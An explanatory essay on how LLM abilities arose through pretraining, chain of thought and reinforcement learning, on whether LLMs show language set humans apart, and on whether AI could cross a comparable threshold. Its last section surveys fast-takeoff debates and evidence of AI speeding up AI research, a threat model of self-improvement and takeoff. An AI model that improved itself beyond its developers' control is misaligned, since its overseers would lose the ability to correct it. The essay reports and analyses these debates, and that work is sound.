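In 2022, Jason Wei and other Google researchers found that large models wrote out their own steps when the prompt included worked solutions. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon showed that the words "Let's think step by step" were often enough to get the same behavior. Neither method changed the model's weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats worked solutions in the prompt as a form of in-context learning.

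OpenAI trained o1 (2024) and DeepSeek trained R1 (2025) with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. The effect of this training is easier to isolate in DeepSeek's R1-Zero than in o1, because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's base model.

| Change | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions in the prompt | PaLM, 540 billion weights | School mathematics | 18% | 57% |
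| "Let's think step by step" | An InstructGPT model | School mathematics | 10% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning and other changes | GPT-4o, then o1 | AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 16% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | AIME 2022–2025 | 10% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 42% | 75% |

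These are large gains, and results in planning and unfamiliar games suggest they go beyond mathematics. Progress was also fast afterwards, as the rise in FrontierMath scores showed. Developers were improving base models and using more computing power over the same period, so reinforcement learning cannot account for all of the progress.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

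pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 2% of the time each, and reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on A but lowers it to zero on B.

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

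Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every mathematics test they used. On one of them, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write solutions that it could already find. By contrast, training on the output of a stronger model enabled the model to solve new problems.

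One reply is that small skills can combine into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already do, which gives it long solutions that the base model did not have. Small errors add up over a long solution, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, it goes from almost never finishing 1,000 steps to finishing about a third of the time. This could be called a new ability or a more reliable old one, but only the improved model can do the task in practice.

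Some evidence also points to changes inside models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in reinforcement learning but were clearly connected with it by the end. Training may have built these features from scratch, as the paper suggests, or they may have been too weak to detect at first.

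Small changes can produce much of the gain. In experiments from the autumn of 2026, reported in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues made Olmo 3 begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". This cue contained no advice about how to solve problems, but it raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% that reinforcement learning achieved.

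"Okay" worked partly because it was the first word in 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. The model then scored 37% when its answers started with "Chicken", up from 2% before the change.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the opening mattered less for a smaller Qwen model on AIME problems. Starting with "Alright" produced 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They then ran the base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but produced 90.5% of the gain. So the trained model made a small number of better choices throughout the solution, and the base model could write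 the rest.

These results undermine the idea that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning from scratch, but they don't show that ordinary text teaches it. Olmo's midtraining data included the output of reasoning models, so an ability "already in the base model" may have come from those models' reinforcement learning. Some of the ability did come from earlier pretraining, since "Okay" helped a little even before midtraining.

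The length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts at each problem could solve all 29 school mathematics problems that reinforcement learning had apparently taught it to solve. But much longer training brought modest further gains, which the paper considers genuine improvements in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do.

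*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, calls the dispute unresolved, and it still is. For small models with short training, most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. That may not hold for the systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026, which have had far more training. Outside researchers cannot test this by running those systems' base models thousands of times, and even millions of attempts by a base model would probably not be enough to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

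### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to be missing from small models and then appears in a large one. GPT-3's arithmetic is a well-known example. The version with 13 billion weights solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything harder, while the one with 175 billion solved 80% of three-digit additions.

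In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and this probability rises steadily with the model's size.

| Model | Each digit right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 60% | 0.6% |
| Third | 70% | 2.8% |
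| Fourth | 80% | 10.7% |
| Largest | 90% | 34.9% |

Each model improves on the previous one by the same amount, but a test that accepts only perfect answers makes the ability seem to appear in the last two. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved more smoothly with size. The largest GPT-3 is also 13 times the size of the next one, and Brown and colleagues tested nothing in between, which exaggerates the jump.

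One reply is that an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and a number with a wrong first digit is useless to a bridge engineer even if the next nine are correct. Steady improvement at each step can therefore cause a real and fairly sudden change in what people can use a model for. Another reply is that some jumps still appear under scores that give partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with such scores, models stayed near chance on certain tasks until their prediction penalty fell below a threshold.

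Induction heads are a good test case because their arrival is visible in the prediction penalty, which can change gradually. But when Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared in the ordinary network too. The network had suddenly improved at copying, and averaging over all tokens had made this look like a sudden improvement in learning from context generally.

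### How much computing is each advance worth?

A gain of five points may be trivial on one test and impressive on another. Tom Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If a model trained with computing *C* performs as well with an improvement as one trained with *C*′ performs without it, then

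compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

If a prompt makes a model perform as well as one with five times as much training, the prompt has a gain of 5. An advance that unlocked general abilities should have a gain that is enormous or impossible to calculate, because no realistic amount of extra training would produce the same abilities without it.

Most published estimates are much smaller. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that many post-training methods are equivalent to multiplying training computing by more than 5, and some by more than 20. The computing used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, so these gains equal roughly one or two years of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that all such improvements together were equivalent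 to multiplying computing by about 3 each year.

The gain from tuning depends heavily on what researchers measure. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 about 135 times as large. Both sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so by this measure tuning helped as much as multiplying the training compute by over 100. On the reading tests where tuning made the model worse, the equivalent multiplier was less than 1.

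The gain from an advance also depends on scale. FLAN's method had a gain of less than 1 for small models, since it made them worse at new tasks. Chain of thought generally helps large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that such an advance can seem to become more valuable over time only because models are growing.

The older estimates mostly cover methods from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between reinforcement learning and scale. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen base model with 4 billion weights scored 10%, the base model with 8 billion scored 20%, and the 4-billion model scored 23% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the scores were 71%, 76% and 84%. Reinforcement learning raised scores more than doubling the model's size did, but how much more is unclear without larger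 base models to compare.

Of these advances, having the model write out its steps is the hardest to replace, because making the model larger is a very poor substitute in some long calculations. But writing out steps helps only if the model has learned which steps to take.

### How the candidates compare

Large-scale pretraining does better on these tests than any later advance, since instruction tuning harmed small models and reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. But pretraining is hardly a single advance, because it combines the transformer, a vast amount of human writing and enough computing to learn from it. No experiment has shown that any one of these would have been enough.

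| Advance | Sudden arrival | Breadth | Necessity | No substitute | Rapid growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pretraining | Mostly gradual | Very broad | Yes, for every other advance here | None found so far | Yes |
| In-context learning | Gradual as models grew | Broad | For learning a new task without changing the weights | Fine-tuning can teach the same tasks one at a time | Yes, but models were also growing |
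| Induction heads | Yes, early in training | Mainly copying | For copying in ordinary transformers | A built-in copying component replaces most of them | No, in-context learning levelled off by the original measure |
| Instruction following | Yes, after brief tuning | Broad, but only in large models | Mostly for ease of use | Examples in the prompt do part of the job | More in use than in ability |
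| Chain of thought | Larger effect in larger models | Problems that need several steps | For some long calculations | Extra size is a very poor substitute | Yes, it led to reasoning models |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Large gains in a short time | Greatest where a program can check answers | Disputed | Many attempts by a base model, on problems within its reach | Yes, especially in mathematics |

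## Do language models show that language set humans apart?

LLMs make it somewhat more plausible that language transformed human thinking, but they are weak evidence that it did. They learned from text written by people who could already reason, whereas the first speakers had no text and hardly any words. Several rival accounts of human evolution would also lead us to expect that a network could learn to reason from so much human writing.

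### A possible route and the actual one

Rothschild says LLMs prove it is possible for exposure to a large amount of language to unlock broad inference. He does not say they prove the language threshold hypothesis, which holds that language was the main step that set us apart from other apes. An argument from that possibility to the hypothesis would need all five of these premises.

| Premise | Support from LLMs |
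|---|---|
| Networks gained broad reasoning by learning from language | Fairly good, although the best models also learned from code, images and reinforcement learning |
| Language can therefore give broad reasoning to a learner that lacks it | Good, for a very large network with a vast amount of text |
| Early humans could have gained it in the same way | Weak, because they were very different learners |
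| They had language before they had broad reasoning | None |
| Nothing else did more to set them apart | None |

LLMs show that language can lead to general intelligence, but not that humans developed it that way. Similarly, Thor Heyerdahl sailed a balsa raft from Peru to Polynesia in 1947 to show that South Americans could have settled the islands. The voyage succeeded, but genetic evidence shows that the Polynesians' ancestors came mainly from Asia.

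A possibility proof can still remove an objection. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten point out that an LLM can't work out what a speaker implies before it is trained. It also isn't systematic, as a system would be if understanding "Mary loves John" meant it could understand "John loves Mary" too. Many researchers thought a learner needed such abilities before it could acquire a language, but LLMs develop them while learning one. We therefore can't assume that our ancestors needed them first.

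Rothschild claims only that language makes some inferences easier for people. Darwin made a stronger claim in 1871. He wrote that a long train of thought needs words, just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra.

### How early humans differed from LLMs

If a child hears 100 million words by the age of ten, a person hearing words at the same rate would need 200,000 to 600,000 years to hear as much language as Olmo 3 processed in pretraining. The BabyLM models, which were trained on about as many words as a child hears, learned little about the world. They were too small to show that a human brain would need more words, but LLMs don't show that a child's amount is enough, because they are trained on far more.

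People also start with more built-in structure than LLMs. Rothschild notes that animals without language can reason about objects, agents and causes, and that much of our own grasp of these things seems to be innate. An LLM has to learn all of it from text. So LLMs learn some things from language that our ancestors already had, and we can infer little from that about what language added to human thought. Evidence that LLMs had acquired abilities that people have and other apes lack would be more relevant.

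The third difference is that people perceive and act in the world, which could make language either less or more important for them. A hunter can learn how antelopes behave by watching them. But as Rothschild observes, a child who learns to speak can also put what she sees into words, which gives her a new source of compact information to reason from. A model trained only on text has no experience of its own to describe, so studying it may lead us to underestimate how much language helps a learner who can perceive and act.

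Some researchers think these differences make LLMs irrelevant to human language. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) contrasts the vast data and power LLMs use with a child's minimal input and a brain that runs on about 20 watts. It concludes that LLMs shed no light on the cognitive architecture that lets children acquire languages. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) concludes, more mildly, that progress in language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes current models as implausible both biologically and as accounts of how a mind develops.

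These are good reasons not to treat an LLM as a model of a child. They weaken the possibility proof less, because it requires only that some learner gained broad reasoning from language. They are a bigger problem for the third premise, where the argument requires early humans to have been similar enough to LLMs for language to have had the same effect.

### Who produced the first content?

An LLM's training text contains proofs, recipes, gossip, repair manuals and arguments about what other people meant. People had to think of all this before a model could learn from it. The first speakers had no such text to learn from, and they also had to invent the words. An untrained LLM that could learn only from its own output would start with random tokens, which contain no information about the world.

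Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten accept that the intelligence of LLMs depends on the work of countless human minds, and add that human intelligence does too. This is a good reply for people alive today, since a child inherits a ready-made vocabulary much as a model does. But this inheritance makes LLMs better evidence about children who grow up with a language than about the people who created the first one.

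Language could still have driven thought if it grew in small steps. Suppose someone notices that certain berries make people ill and starts using a sound for them. Her children learn the distinction easily because it has a name, which leaves them free to notice something else. Over thousands of generations, a group could build up concepts that no individual could have worked out alone. But each step begins with someone noticing something that has no name yet, so thought and language would have developed together, and it would be hard to call either one the main step.

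This process also needs people who want to inform one another. In *Communicating Without Conventions*, Tomasello argues that the basic structure of human communication does not depend on language. When people can't use language, they often make themselves understood with gestures they invent on the spot. If the first speakers could already do this, they had some grasp of what others knew and intended before they had any words.

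The dates don't show whether language or general intelligence came first. Fedorenko and colleagues cite an estimate that language emerged between 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ago. They avoid strong claims about its origins because brains do not fossilise and a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another.

A more relevant experiment would start without human text. Researchers could put a population of artificial agents in a simulated world, let them invent signals, and regularly replace some of them with untrained newcomers. Agents in a second population could copy one another's actions but not send signals. If reasoning improved over the generations only in the first population, the result would show that language can help create the content it carries. It would still show only what is possible, not what happened in human evolution, but the agents, like the first speakers, would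 have no existing language to learn from.

### Rival accounts of human distinctiveness

The strongest claim for language as the driver of human intelligence is that words make concepts possible. Dennett wrote in 1993 that "concepts are things in our world because we have language". Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten make the weaker claim that human intelligence comes more from the support of language and the rest of culture than from the power of individual minds.

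Fedorenko and colleagues think that language mostly reflects abilities that come from other sources. Brain areas that handle more than perception and movement grew disproportionately during human evolution, and they contain several separate networks, including the language network. Nobody knows whether the growth of one network drove the growth of the others. Fedorenko and colleagues think it more likely that the networks grew in parallel, because planning, understanding other people and communicating would each have helped our ancestors survive. They also point out that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have nearly typical language along with an intellectual disability. So even in a human brain, good language does not guarantee equally good reasoning, though language may still help people reason.

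The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people are clever mainly because communities share information across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Henrich also sees languages as products of this process, which made them better tools for communication. This account overlaps with both of the others, but it places more of human intelligence in the group and less in any one brain.

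Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and Sharing Intentions*, start with cooperation. To compete with you for fruit, I need only predict what you will do, but to hunt with you, I also need us to agree on a goal and coordinate our plans. They suggest that people who were good at this gained an advantage, perhaps around 150,000 years ago, and that their cooperation eventually made cumulative culture possible. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, describes language as the way people coordinate joint activities.

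Tomasello and Moll (2010) describe a comparison in which two-year-old children were about as good as chimpanzees and orangutans at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at imitating, communicating with gestures and reading intentions. This suggests that children surpass apes in social skills first, although two-year-olds have already begun to learn a language. Apes that grow up among people and learn symbols become more like humans but still differ greatly from them. The bonobo Kanzi, for example, used symbols mainly to make requests rather than just to inform people or share an interest. This is evidence against the idea that learning symbols is enough to give an ape a humanlike mind, but Kanzi never acquired a full human language.

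### Symbols before speech

Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) propose in *Symbols and mental programs* that people have several inner languages, for subjects such as geometry, music and mathematics. Each combines a few symbols into nested instructions, as a computer program does. A square, for instance, is "draw a line and turn 90 degrees", repeated four times. *Homo erectus* engraved zigzags on a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago, whereas other primates never draw such patterns, even after years of contact with people and access to pencils. Estimates of when language began vary so widely that the zigzags could be older or younger than language.

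In one experiment, people and baboons looked for the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. Five were the same apart from their size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found it much more easily when the other five were regular, like squares. French preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling both showed this effect. The baboons did not, even after extensive training. An ordinary image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors well, but predicting people's errors required a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

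Brain scans of people following geometric sequences showed activity in areas outside the language network. But every human group in the baboon experiment had a language, so the comparison can't show whether language helped people develop this sense of geometry.

If people need inborn symbols to reason as they do, a network without them should learn logical rules differently. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman tested this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), using data from an earlier experiment on people. Participants had to work out what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" meant. They saw sets of shapes, picked out the ones they thought were wudsy, and were then told the right answers. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". The best previous account of how people learn such rules was a symbolic model, which starts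 with logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" and searches for a combination that explains the examples.

Loo and colleagues gave the same task in words to Gemma, a Google base model with 7 billion weights and no built-in logical operators. In the last quarter of each list, Gemma labelled 84.0% of the objects correctly, compared with 83.5% for people. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers, because the symbolic model had also been fitted to them.

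| Version of Gemma | Correct in the last quarter | Variation in people's answers explained, on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on people's answers | Lower than the version below | 84.8% |
| Tuned on the correct answers | 92.7% | 57.6% |

The version tuned on people's answers matched people, including their mistakes, significantly better than the symbolic model did. It matched them about equally well on 20 rules left out of its tuning, but these used the same operators as the other rules. The tuning hardly helped with rules about which colour was in the majority. The model also never learned some rules that people can learn, such as "same colour as another object".

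This weakens the case that learning logical rules as people do requires inborn symbols. It does not show that people lack such symbols, and Gemma may have acquired its own from its training text. That text included countless sentences and programs containing "and", "or" and "not", all ultimately written by people who could already use them. Loo and colleagues leave open whether the model's operators are the standard logical ones.

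### What each account predicts about models

These accounts are about people, so we have to extrapolate to get predictions about models.

| What set humans apart | What we would expect of models | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Language as a tool for thinking | Systems trained on language reason broadly, and others struggle to | True so far, but LLMs have also had the most computing |
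| Several better ways of thinking, with language to pass on the results | Models can be fluent without reasoning, and learn to reason from the content of text | Small models are fluent without reasoning, and meaningless structure gives only a limited head start |
| Accumulated culture | Models become capable by learning what people have already worked out | Largely true, though recent mathematical proofs go further |
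| Sharing goals and attention | Models can learn from a culture without wanting to share anything, but could not have started one | The first part seems true; the second is largely untested |
| An inborn capacity for symbols | Networks without built-in symbols have trouble learning rules as people do | Doubtful for simple logic, more plausible for some rules that compare objects |

The success of LLMs fits the first three accounts about equally well, because ordinary text contains words, recorded thoughts and culture together. It has little bearing on the fourth, which is about how people came to have culture.

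### How far should LLMs change your mind?

Suppose you are undecided between two of these accounts. On the driver account, language was the main source of broad human reasoning. On the transmission account, it mostly passed on what other faculties had worked out. To keep the example simple, assume that one of them is right. You then learn that networks trained mainly on text can reason broadly. Bayes' rule gives

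new odds = old odds × P(result | driver) ÷ P(result | transmission).

The probabilities have to come from judgement, and those used here are only illustrative. Say the result had a 60% chance on the driver account. It wasn't certain, because a network with no senses might have learned little from text even if language transformed a species that had them. Say it had a 40% chance on the transmission account. If people use language to record what they have worked out, a good enough predictor might learn to reason from the record. Starting from even odds, you get

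1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5,

so your confidence in the driver account should rise from 50% to 60%. Somebody who began at 20% should move to about 27%.

Under the transmission account, language is very good at conveying knowledge, so it is hard to defend giving the result only a 10% chance if that account is true. If you do assume 10%, your confidence should rise from 50% to 86%.

Other results about models could favor the transmission account. Suppose the limited benefit of training on meaningless brackets was 60% likely under the driver account and 80% likely under the transmission account. If the two results are independent given either account, the odds for the driver account fall to 1.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, a probability of about 53%.

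Evidence about whether broad reasoning or language came first could matter much more. Archaeologists might have a 5% chance of finding good evidence that our ancestors reasoned broadly long before they had language if the driver account is true, and a 50% chance if the transmission account is true. With those numbers, finding it would lower confidence in the driver account from 53% to about 10%. Such evidence would be hard to find, because stone tools can show that their makers planned ahead but not whether they had language.

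## Could AI cross a threshold comparable to language?

AI could cross a threshold comparable to language, but language itself is unlikely to be that threshold, because LLMs have had it from the start. The best candidate is AI that speeds up AI research, since each improvement can then help produce the next. In late 2026, AI was probably speeding up research at leading companies, but nobody had shown that the process could sustain itself.

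### Chimpanzees in the takeoff debate

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson over how fast AI takeoff would be. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected AI to take between a few hours and a few years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

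Yudkowsky often points to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a person has about four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase changed little, but the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. He infers that making AI steadily larger or better might bring many modest gains and then an enormous one.

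The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on knowledge, so small changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do want useful systems, so they should make such changes as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to hire salespeople. Its sales leap when it finally hires some, but few companies make that mistake.

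The gradual takeoff Christiano expects would still be very fast. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and he expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers are trying to build general systems. But he argued that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. LLMs give this point some support, since developers trained them to predict text and they learned to do many other things. Most of those abilities improved gradually, however.

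Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined whether small changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. He thinks they already have fairly good memories and social skills but lack language, teaching and accurate imitation. He considered three explanations and gave each a very rough probability.

| Why chimpanzees lack a culture like ours | Probability | Implication for AI |
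|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until other skills are good enough | 40% | Ability could rise quickly once those skills are in place |
| Evolution missed a fairly simple change, partly because language is no use to a lone speaker | 45% | Progress should be gradual if developers do not miss similar changes |
| Cultural skills are complex and build on other skills | 15% | Developers could add them quickly once AI has the other skills |

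Copying shows how culture could suddenly become useful. If each generation passes a skill on with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

generations. It lasts 10 generations if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. A small improvement in imitation can therefore make a large difference to how much a group retains. The overall change might still look gradual, because catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become secure at different times.

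Ngo also doubts that developers will always pursue the right ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in 1969. The later someone finds an important idea, the more computing power is available to apply it, so the jump could be larger.

Christiano's reply requires both that evolution would have made smoother progress if it had selected for culture, and that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo gave these claims probabilities of about 50% and 30%. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15%. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he considered these arguments speculative. Takeoff could also be gradual for some other reason.

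### Has AI already had the benefit of culture?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the human leap by what happens to learning when an animal dies. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he points out that most animals lose nearly everything they have learned, because only their genes pass to the next generation. Culture let people pass on some of their learning too. Pope estimates how much difference this made:

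2 brain updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 passed on = 120,000

Evolution gets one update per generation, so by these figures culture advances about 100,000 times as fast. The inputs are guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about 100 times as fast.

Pope argues that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computing into one large model and train it on text that contains what earlier generations of people passed on. They usually start each model from scratch, but each uses far more computing than the last. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, each with five times the computing of the last. All the earlier models together would have used a quarter as much as the newest (1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1/4). Recovering all that work would be equivalent to having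 25% more computing, rather than 100,000 times more.

This is a strong argument that AI has already had most of the benefit that culture gave people, and it fits the evidence that models learn much of their reasoning from what people have written. But it leaves out what models learn after training. An agent may spend a day working out how a company's software behaves, and unless somebody saves the result, the next copy has to start again. As agents do more work, more of this learning is lost.

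*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also accepts that language may not be a threshold for AI. It argues that there are probably others, such as lasting memory or AI that builds better AI. Since nobody knows exactly what took humans across their threshold, nobody can tell how close AI is to one. Increasing model size alone has not produced a comparable leap so far. By an unofficial estimate, GPT-4 was about 1,200 times as large as GPT-2, or about five successive fourfold increases.

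### How a smooth change can have abrupt results

The website compares AI to nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Adding uranium raises this average smoothly, but the result changes completely once the average passes one.

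The same could happen if AI helps to improve AI. Suppose each improvement enables researchers to make a further improvement *k* times as large. After *n* rounds, the total improvement is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹.

If *k* is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), but if *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
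| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 45,497 |

After ten rounds, nothing special seems to happen as *k* passes 1, but after 50, raising *k* from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the total more than 100 times as large. In practice, *k* would rise as AI took over more of the research and fall as the easy ideas ran out or experiments had to wait for chips.

Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In this model, that means *k* rises gradually, so people who measure it should get some warning, even if Yudkowsky is right that the results change abruptly. How much warning they get depends on how quickly *k* rises, which can't be inferred from the chimpanzee comparison.

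### Memory that lasts

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Continual learning would let a model update its weights as it works, without losing older skills. It could then improve at a job over months, as a new employee does, and learn things nobody has written down, such as which experiments tend to fail in a particular laboratory.

Existing systems partly achieve this by keeping notes. For example, on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better once software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, an abrupt gain from a simple kind of memory. But the games are short and the model's weights did not change, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could learn a profession this way. Notes also work best for knowledge that is easy to put into words.

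Lasting memory could become useful quite suddenly even if the methods improve slowly. The formula for copying a skill applies too. If a model has a 99% chance of keeping an old lesson each time it learns a new one, the old lesson lasts for about 100 new lessons on average. At 99.9%, it lasts for about 1,000. A model that learned several things a day would forget most of its early lessons within weeks at 99%, but could keep many of them for most of a year at 99.9%.

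### Lessons shared between copies

People have to put what they know into words, and their listeners have to work to understand it. Copies of a model have identical weights, so developers could in principle add what one copy learns to all the others. If 10,000 copies each spent a day on a different legal case, every copy could end the day with about 27 years of experience.

Developers already do something like this in training. Thousands of chips process different pieces of text, and the training program combines the resulting adjustments into one set of weights. After a model's release, its developer can collect examples of good work and train the next version on them. Agents can also read each other's notes. These methods have developed gradually, and copying a network's weights is as old as neural networks, so copying alone is not a new threshold.

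Sharing lessons continuously, while the copies work, would be new. It depends on continual learning, because a copy that retains nothing has nothing lasting to share. It would also be hard to do well, because many copies would learn the same thing, some of their lessons would conflict, and a mistake could spread to all of them at once. Customers may also refuse to let a model carry what it learns from their data to other customers.

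AIs that continually learned and shared what they learned would have the closest equivalent to human culture. Pope says a related process, in which AIs seek out new data to learn from, is one of two that could still cause a fast takeoff. He expects such a takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one, because AIs would not suddenly gain a way of learning many times faster than any before it.

### AI that improves AI research

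Pope's other process is AI helping to develop better AI. This would have the widest effects, because it could lead to continual learning, a better network design or something nobody has thought of.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot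 properly check the conclusion.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing for training. If each used to supply half the growth and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total.
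2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing for experiments has not sped up, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed to keep up the pace.

Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

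Faster coding alone could not do this. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how the rest of the work can slow research. If researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and interpreting results, they would get only twice as much done even if AI made coding instantaneous. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

Research judgement is also where models are weakest. One task in METR's November update to its evaluations, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Progress was still exponential on tasks with answers that a program can check.

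OpenAI's figures also show rapid but uneven progress. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set priorities and chose which ideas to pursue, and the company did not expect overall progress to grow as fast as its measures of agents' activity.

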